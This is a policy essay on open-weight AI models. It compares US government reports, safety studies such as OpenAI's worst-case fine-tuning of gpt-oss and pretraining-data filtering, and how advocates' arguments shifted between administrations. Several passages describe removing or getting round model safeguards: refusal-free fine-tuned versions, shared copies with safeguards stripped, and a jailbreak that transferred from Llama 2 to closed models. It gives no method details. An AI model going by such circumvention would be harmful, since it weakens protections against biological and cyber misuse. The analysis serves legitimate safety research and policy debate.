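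The comparison works fairly well for flaws that users want fixed. A company whose customer-service model leaks personal data will want to know and will replace the model with a better one. In a related example from NTIA, a developer who turns a general model into a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health content that the original developer might never have thought of.

Models are harder to inspect than software, though. Programmers can read source code, but researchers have to run experiments to infer what a model has learned, because nobody can read billions of weights. Perplexity had all of R1's weights and still missed refusals in the version it was selling. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model to check how it came to behave as it does.

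The comparison fails altogether for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model sees its safeguards as an obstacle and has no reason to install a corrected version. NTIA recognised this difference, writing that harms are easier to prevent when the person deploying a model does not want them.

### Safety in the NTIA report and the Action Plan

NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the 2024 report, describes the risks of open weights and then their benefits for cyber defence, safety research and auditing. It omits the resilience argument but makes the other two in full.

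On defence, NTIA reasoned that a model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help the people who repair software find them. On research, it noted that Meta's Llama 2 had let outsiders study reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and was introduced by OpenAI, which keeps most of its weights private. On auditing, NTIA thought that access to weights was "necessary for most useful testing", though not enough for a thorough examination.

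NTIA qualified each benefit. It said that many developers do their best work on cyber defence internally, and warned that open weights could let some developers ignore safety practices and start a race to the bottom. It also noted that experiments on open models can help attackers as well as researchers. For example, one method of getting round Llama 2's safeguards also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude.

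NTIA conceded in its overview, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that quantifying the benefits and risks would be "extremely difficult" even if it could perfectly predict what future models would do.

The Action Plan's two paragraphs on open models mention none of these benefits, though the White House was still interested in the underlying problems. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for a programme on interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency. It also wanted academics to test AI systems for weaknesses, and operators of critical infrastructure to defend themselves with AI tools.

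The plan does not connect any of this with open weights. Its section on open models says that academics need weights for rigorous experiments. A reader could easily combine that with the passage on interpretability to reconstruct NTIA's argument, but the plan does not make it. The White House dropped the safety argument from its official case for openness and kept the research that the argument was supposed to support.

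Trump's order of June 2026 revived part of the defence argument, again without open weights. It provides for early access on the premise that defenders need strong models, but this access goes to a chosen group, operators of critical infrastructure, before release.

### What outsiders learn from published weights

Kimi K3 illustrates the transparency argument well. Before the weights were public, Moonshot's hosting had limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the testing a security company could do with its own copy. Irregular ran three sets of tests, from short technical tasks to an open-ended search for flaws in real targets, and found that the model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

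But outsiders can sometimes examine a model without its weights being published. CAISI tested closed American models without their external safeguards, with the developers' cooperation. Developers could also give their weights only to trusted auditors. Supporters of openness can reply that the developer or the government would then choose the auditors, and that nobody else could check their work. Without needing anyone's permission, Rager and colleagues found the refusals that Perplexity had missed.

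Timing is a bigger problem, because the wider public can examine a model only after it is published, when it is too late to withdraw it. Outsiders who then find a dangerous ability can warn people and help improve the next model.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what a determined attacker could do with it after removing the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a poor measure of this risk. The researchers therefore made private versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that did not refuse, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

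They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and on that one it led by one point. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

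In cybersecurity, the altered model again scored below o3. Neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Extra training helped little, mainly because the altered model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored higher than the other open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated its advantage.

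The study is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk in those two fields in 2025. It does not show that the release made anyone safer, because the researchers did not measure what defenders or auditors would gain. They also acknowledged that their training data was limited and that other tools might have improved the model's performance.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had judged its own model under its own rules with no outside oversight. They also thought that comparing each release with existing models created a baseline that shifted as new models appeared. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues shared the concern about a shifting baseline, and warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk because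 small increases can add up.

They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need better safeguards to keep releasing weights safely. Özcan and colleagues report that people were already sharing hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

### Models that never learn dangerous things

If people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous things in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Some were trained on an ordinary collection of text, and others on the same collection without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, and filtering added less than 1%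 to the computation used for training.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and performed just as well on unrelated ones. They also withstood further training on the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. This is some of the best evidence that openness and safety are compatible, because the protection remains after the developer has lost control of the weights.

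Filtering is only partial protection. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood every attack. The models were also far smaller than the leading open ones. OpenAI had a less encouraging result. It roughly halved the amount of some biology text in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The remaining text may have been enough to learn from.

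Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of a model than biology. A model can be a good coding assistant without detailed knowledge of biological viruses, but finding software flaws depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026, Moonshot tested how far filtering could go by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It tried to keep the model's general coding skills, according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

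Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the filtering meant to cut its hacking skills, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than its last one.

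Moonshot's stated aim allowed this, because it was only to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, and below the best closed models. But if every developer aims only to stay behind the leader, open models can keep getting more dangerous, the gradual rise Wallace and colleagues had warned about.

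China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release. The proposal came too late to have shaped most of the training, though Moonshot may have seen the controls coming. Whatever its reasons, the Chinese developer gave up some capability in an open model and published how much was lost, without any American rule requiring it.

### Whether defenders benefit more than attackers

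The defence argument depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers adopt the models faster. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects defenders to have the advantage because they greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so better tools change less for them. He adds that AI capable of deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without transforming how criminals work.

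These premises support wide access to strong models more than they support publishing weights. Saxe himself concludes that developers should offer the best cyber abilities through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He argues for releasing more open weights for a different reason, the risk that American laboratories will abandon that market.

Closed developers have been more cautious than Saxe would like. In September 2026 OpenAI decided to restrict the full cyber abilities of its Astra model to a limited group of testers, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to be in such a group. Moonshot's defence of open weights applies best to users like these. Moonshot said that open weights let more organisations secure their own software, including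 old systems that get little attention.

But the organisations with neglected systems are often slow to install repairs, and attackers need only one flaw that someone has not yet fixed.

Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for American open models, reconsidered his position in October. A few weeks earlier he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open-weight model in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

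A rush of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people began calling "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies faced. He still thought open models helped balance attack and defence, and noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

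A sudden rise in vulnerability disclosures may mean that defenders are making good use of AI, since reporting a flaw gives the software's makers a chance to fix it. It may also mean that attackers are finding more flaws that nobody reports. A count of disclosures also does not show whether open or closed models found the flaws, so it cannot by itself support the argument for publishing weights.

### Weights that nobody can recall

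A developer can later publish a safe model it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back a dangerous one it has published. This matters more because people keep finding better ways to use existing models, so a model can turn out to be more dangerous than it seemed in tests. In a warning quoted by The Decoder, AISI described the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since waiting for clear harm could mean acting too late.

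The industry letter's signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Their claim that the benefits are worth an irreversible risk depends on the uncertain premise that defenders benefit more than attackers.

Low marginal risk is a better reply for models that trail others, and OpenAI made roughly this argument for gpt-oss. The argument does not work for the most capable open model, which some developer always has to release.

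Supporters can also point out that open weights are resilient because copies are permanent. But that applies to criminals' copies as well as hospitals', and nobody has found a way to give one group permanent access without the other.

Tiered release is meant to delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. In their later article, they suggest that developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They also want society to prepare, for instance with better screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger security for power grids. Such preparation would make society more resilient to the misuse of AI, whereas the industry letter's signatories wanted resilience in the sense of not depending on a few providers.

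Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has applied a similar idea to its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes stages such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model too risky to publish now might become acceptable once defenders have improved their systems.

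Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and studied what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The use of outside testers addresses part of the criticism of OpenAI's study, though the company still made the final decision.

The early stages of a staged release could make a model look safer than it is, because monitored users may behave better than unmonitored ones. The stages also have to be short, as the company acknowledges, because lessons about defence soon go out of date. A rival that skips the stages can publish an equally capable model first.

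Thinking Machines Lab's approach is close to NTIA's. It counts outside inspection as a benefit, takes misuse seriously and adjusts to new evidence. The main change is that a company does the monitoring that NTIA wanted the government to do.

### Safety as a reason for American leadership

In September 2026, Hedlin presented American leadership in open models as a safety policy in itself. He argued that if the United States banned open weights, the rest of the world would keep using Chinese ones for their price and flexibility. He thought the United States was better placed to learn how to remove dangerous abilities and build lasting safeguards, because it has many safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity.

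He wanted the United States to share these methods with China, much as it had shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. He also expected American open models to make an agreement easier, because both governments would be limiting their own developers. An American proposal to limit only Chinese models would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

This argument assumes rivalry with China, but its aim is still safety. A government that only wanted a larger market share would have little reason to give its rival better safeguards. NTIA argued in 2024 that the benefits came from openness itself, whoever made the model. In Hedlin's version, they depend on American developers making safer models than Chinese developers do.

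A safer American model could win over startups and universities, but criminals will choose the most useful model they can find, and the dangerous alternatives would still be available. Hedlin's plan therefore depends on Chinese developers adopting the safeguards too. Moonshot's cuts suggest that some would be willing, but also that the methods available in 2026 do not remove much hacking ability.

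He proposed that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, so safety would directly affect a developer's income. He also wanted agencies to prefer secure American open models where they need to run a model themselves, and he wanted closed laboratories to sell open developers the right to distil closed models.

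The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published a month later, gives safety a smaller role. The leading laboratories were asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law to let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The think tank proposed granting this protection to laboratories that agreed to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

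The security benefits in this bargain come from cooperation between closed laboratories. Open weights are meant to increase competition and keep China from dominating the market, and each release has to meet a safety condition. The proposal depends only on the claim that some open models are safe enough to release, which is weaker than NTIA's claim that openness improves safety.

The release schedule could also conflict with the evaluations. Businesses would plan around the next release, and a laboratory might fear losing its legal protection if it missed the date, so evaluators would be under pressure to pass a model that needed more work. For the evaluations to protect anyone, the law would have to let a laboratory delay a release for safety reasons without letting it use safety as an excuse to stop publishing.

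## What the same advocates told each administration

Meta was one of several organisations that wrote to both administrations about open weights, first in the spring of 2024 and again in March 2025. Its second letter apparently left safety out of the case for open weights, four months before the White House did the same. Comparing letters from the same organisation rules out a change of speaker as the reason for a change in argument.

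### Two requests for advice

The Biden administration's request, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), was entirely about open weights and included detailed questions on risk, competition, research and equity, and one on national security and human rights. The Trump administration's request, in the Federal Register (2025), invited "priority actions" for a plan covering AI as a whole. It suggested 20 topics, including open-source development, safety standards and export controls, but contained no specific questions, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). Responses could be no longer than 15 pages, according to CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). An organisation might therefore have dropped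 an argument in 2025 only because nobody had asked about it.

The table compares three organisations. For Hugging Face, it covers two full submissions (Hugging Face, 2024, 2025). For the think tank CNAS, it covers the excerpts CNAS published from Withers's 2024 response and the recommendations listed in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025). For Meta, it covers the summary and introduction of Meta (2024), which is at least 47 pages long, and an account of Meta's 2025 submission in *America crafts an AI action plan* by the newsletter Platformer, which received the submission from Meta.

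"Much" means a subject has its own section or comes up throughout, "some" means at least a paragraph, and "little" means a sentence or two. These are judgements of emphasis, not word counts. "Competition" means competition between companies.

| | Hugging Face | CNAS | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First main point** | What "open" means, then American leadership | How far open models trail closed ones, then AI infrastructure | American leadership, then not reported |
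| **China** | Not named in either year | Much in both years | "Other countries", then China by name |
| **Competition** | Some in both years | Little, then none | Some, then not reported |
| **Research** | Much in both years | Little in both years | Little, then not reported |
| **Transparency** | Much, then some | Some, then little | Some, then not reported |
| **Safety** | Much, then little, with a section on security instead | Much in both years | Much, then none |

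### Meta removes the safety case

Meta's case changed most. In 2024 it told NTIA that it released models "responsibly", and described its reviews for privacy, fairness and safety. It wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and gave examples from its own work. It had limited access to Audiobox, its audio-generating model, to a small group of researchers because people might use such tools to imitate someone's voice, and had held back a model that decodes images from brain activity. It wanted NTIA and the standards institute NIST to develop common risk tests with thresholds, similar to the monitoring NTIA later recommended.

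Platformer found that Meta's submission a year later did not contain the word "safety". Its counts are not exact, since it found the word only once in OpenAI's submission, which uses it at least three times. But even if Platformer missed one or two mentions in Meta's submission, the change from 2024 would still be big. According to its contents page, Meta's 2024 submission had about seven pages comparing the risks of open and closed models and another nine on how to manage them.

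Most of Meta's 2025 submission still argued for open models, which it called "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for everyone else and spread "authoritarian values". Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention the Chinese researchers who had used Llama to build military applications.

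Meta's 2025 argument about China was partly one it had already made in 2024. Meta began its 2024 summary by calling open source the foundation of American innovation and technological leadership. It also warned NTIA that restrictions would leave a vacuum for other countries to fill, with "no guarantee" that their models would reflect American values. It argued against export controls in both years. Its example in 2024 was the American limits on encryption in early web browsers, which the government later relaxed, and in 2025 it was DeepSeek. In 2025 Meta kept its argument about American influence and named China as the rival, but removed the safety case that had accompanied it.

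### Hugging Face finds new uses for the same facts

Hugging Face kept most of its evidence but used it to make a different argument. In 2024 it wrote that "maximally open" systems, which come with their training data, help people find flaws and biases. In 2025 it used the same phrase but said such models help investigators certify that a system is secure enough for critical settings.

It treated the stability of downloaded models the same way. In 2024 it complained that companies can change the model behind an API at any time, which makes researchers' results unreliable. In 2025 it presented that stability as a benefit to businesses and other users that need a system to behave consistently.

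Hugging Face told NTIA that open-source software was worth $8.8 trillion to its users, compared with a supply-side value of a little over $4 billion, as evidence that open models would help competition and startups. It gave the White House rounded versions of these figures, but used them instead to support the claim that the United States "must lead in open-source AI".

Hugging Face dropped other parts of its 2024 case from its 2025 submission. In 2024 it had told NTIA that sexual images made without the subject's consent were the most serious and pressing risk from new models, and had recommended learning from the European Union's AI Office. The 2025 submission includes neither point, and it doesn't contain the word "bias". It is only about a third as long, so Hugging Face had to cut something, but it still added new material on energy use and efficiency.

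It also changed its description of itself from a company "based in the U.S. and France" in 2024 to a "U.S. company" in 2025. In 2025 it said it wanted AI development to remain "aligned with American values", four months before the Action Plan used similar words.

Hugging Face did not adopt the argument about rivalry with China. In 2025 it named neither China nor DeepSeek, though it did mention Open R1, its project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model openly. The company may have had a commercial reason to avoid the argument, since many popular models on its site are Chinese. It saw its case as a continuation of the one it had made before, and its *AI Policy @🤗* (2025) described the submission as a chance to "(re-)assert" the role of open systems.

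### CNAS and Mozilla change little

The CNAS pair is the most consistent of the three, although CNAS was never a straightforward advocate of openness. In 2024 Withers told NTIA that published weights "do not differentially bolster U.S. national security interests", because foreigners can use them as easily as Americans can. He thought adversaries might gain more, since the United States was ahead and free weights let Chinese laboratories get round the chip controls. He suggested that while the US lead lasted, the government could encourage the spread of American models about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the release of the most advanced ones.

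Withers also expected open models to find it harder to keep up with closed ones because of rising costs, secrecy and a shortage of good training data. Within a year, R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1, which was evidence against both that expectation and the idea of a comfortable American lead. Yet the advice on open weights barely changed. In March 2025, Chilukuri and colleagues, including Withers, told the White House to "continue to assess the risks of open weight models" and to be ready to protect highly sensitive capabilities if any emerged. NTIA had taken essentially the same position in July 2024, but the new administration left it out of its own case for open models.

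They added one proposal, a system for quickly removing censorship from Chinese open models. In 2024 Withers had worried about Chinese companies building on American models, but the new proposal makes sense only if people outside China are building on Chinese ones. Perplexity had published its retrained version of R1 a month earlier, so the idea was already practical.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, seems to have changed its arguments least among committed advocates of openness. In 2024 it and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter to Biden's Commerce Secretary with nearly 50 signatories. That year Mozilla also linked its support for open models to its history of "fighting corporate consolidation on the Internet". In 2025, summarising its response to the White House, it warned that a "handful of dominant tech companies" could come to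 control the main AI systems. It also asked for strong federal legislation, according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025), and told the White House that "well-designed regulation is needed to make AI more trustworthy". Trump had revoked Biden's AI order less than two months before, so his officials would not have welcomed this advice.

The Open Source Initiative told NTIA about its work on a definition of open-source AI. In *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025), it asked the White House to base its policy on the finished definition.

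### What other advocates put first

An organisation's opening point is a rough guide to what it thinks will persuade the reader. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, began its response to NTIA (Stanford HAI, 2024) by asking officials to consider the marginal risk of open models. The first recommendation in Stanford HAI (2025) was to promote open innovation "as a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness", and the third was evidence-based policy that would protect Americans.

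The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, also gave marginal risk less prominence, as the White House did. In 2024 it asked for independent research into ways of measuring marginal risk, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. In 2025 the first of its four points was that an open-source ecosystem is good for the American economy.

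OpenAI's change of tone was sharper. OpenAI (2024) opened with "There are many paths to safe and beneficial AI." OpenAI (2025) opened with a quotation from Trump's order on American AI dominance, and its first paragraph described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". But in 2025 OpenAI was answering a question about all of AI policy, and most of its submission concerned copyright, export controls, state laws and infrastructure.

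### The questions, DeepSeek or the audience

The difference between the two requests explains some of the omissions. NTIA had asked whether open models could reduce or advance equity in areas such as health care, housing and criminal justice, and Hugging Face's remarks about bias partly answered that question. The White House did not ask about equity, and its page limit left less room to discuss it. But its list of topics included safety standards, so Meta could have discussed safety if it had thought this would help.

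The questions each administration asked do less to explain what organisations added. NTIA had asked how open weights could support national security, and Hugging Face skipped the question. A year later, Hugging Face made American leadership its first theme. The White House had encouraged that emphasis by asking for a plan to strengthen America's position, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the question and how much from the new audience.

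OpenAI called DeepSeek's R1 noteworthy as a "gauge of the state of this competition" and concluded that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. But Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before the company became well known.

Meta's record supports this. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (November 2024), the company said it wanted American open models to succeed "over models from China and elsewhere". It predicted that an open standard would emerge for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. DeepSeek had not yet released R1 and Biden was still president, so neither DeepSeek's success nor Trump's return to office can have produced the argument. A more likely prompt was the report that month about Llama and the Chinese military, which gave Meta a reason to show that its open models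 served American interests. Meta may also have been preparing for a possible Trump victory.

There is good evidence that advocates adapted to their audience. *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (Axios, 2025) reported that officials had made clear before the deadline that beating China was a major priority. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic still wanted the government to test models for danger, but it argued for this in national security terms and pointed out that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. Hugging Face's new description of itself is minor but useful evidence, because neither R1 nor the wording of the request gave it any reason to stop mentioning France.

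Meta also made different arguments to different readers under the same administration. Its argument to the White House was about the race with China. In September 2025, when Meta offered Llama to federal agencies, its *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) promised them "full control over data processing and storage" and lower costs. Meta's *AI for all*, an advertisement on Axios, said that open models "level the playing field" for businesses, startups and researchers. These arguments are compatible, and Meta may have believed all of them. This pattern suggests that Meta had not necessarily given up an argument when it left it out of a letter to the White House.

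The same caution applies to the 2024 statements. The joint civil society letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) praised the Biden administration's work on AI's benefits and risks. Meta praised the AI Safety Institute and federal work on standards. Meta had a practical reason to sound careful. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-source models*, the Biden administration's reputation for being less friendly to open models led companies such as Meta to launch publicity campaigns for them. Meta's emphasis on safety in 2024 may have suited its readers as well as its emphasis on China did in 2025. We cannot tell from the two submissions which emphasis was closer to the company's own view.

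Adapting to the audience is therefore the best explanation for Meta's silence on safety and Hugging Face's patriotic language. It doesn't explain why Mozilla asked for regulation or why CNAS asked for continued attention to risk. DeepSeek explains details such as CNAS's proposal on censorship better than it explains the general turn towards rivalry, which Meta had begun earlier.

Every 2025 submission came after both the release of DeepSeek's R1 and Trump's inauguration, so comparing the pairs cannot show how much each contributed to the change. Letters that the same organisations sent to other governments in early 2025 would be a better test. If an advocate also stressed the Chinese threat to officials in Brussels, R1 would be a more plausible cause than Trump.

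The sample is also tiny. The three pairs come from prominent organisations, while NITRD, which collected the responses for the White House, published 10,068 responses. Small companies and individuals may have argued differently. The Open Source Initiative reported that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has built a database analysing all the 2025 submissions. The database could show how common the China argument was that year, but a comparison with 2024 would need the same analysis of the comments NTIA received.

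### What the advocates released

OpenAI gave openness only a few sentences in its 2025 submission. It called open versus closed models "a false choice", wrote that "we need both", and said open models would help attract friendly countries to American technology. It released gpt-oss that August and signed the industry letter in July 2026, but still didn't release the weights of its strongest models.

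Meta moved the other way. In 2024 it had warned NTIA that publishing a model "might not make business sense" at first or at all because of the cost of training, and cited estimates that the next generation would cost more than $1 billion. According to To Vima, Meta changed strategy after the reception of its open Llama 4 in 2025. Its later model Muse Spark was proprietary, a choice more consistent with its warning about business sense than with its arguments about safety or China.

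Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. It had distilled them from Muse Spark, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Nolan suggested that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much like OpenAI, Meta now published smaller models and kept better ones to itself.

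Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on the same day. He called for the United States to compete with China and prevent "government tyranny" over AI, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. He also wanted "superintelligence", AI more capable than people, to be available to everyone. The essay combined the rivalry argument with the older fear of concentrated power, but applied that fear to the government.

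To Vima reported that Zuckerberg nonetheless opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked instead for fewer American limits on data use and distillation. Fewer limits would help Meta make more models like Glimmer, but Muse Spark's weights would remain closed, and its users would still depend on Meta for access.
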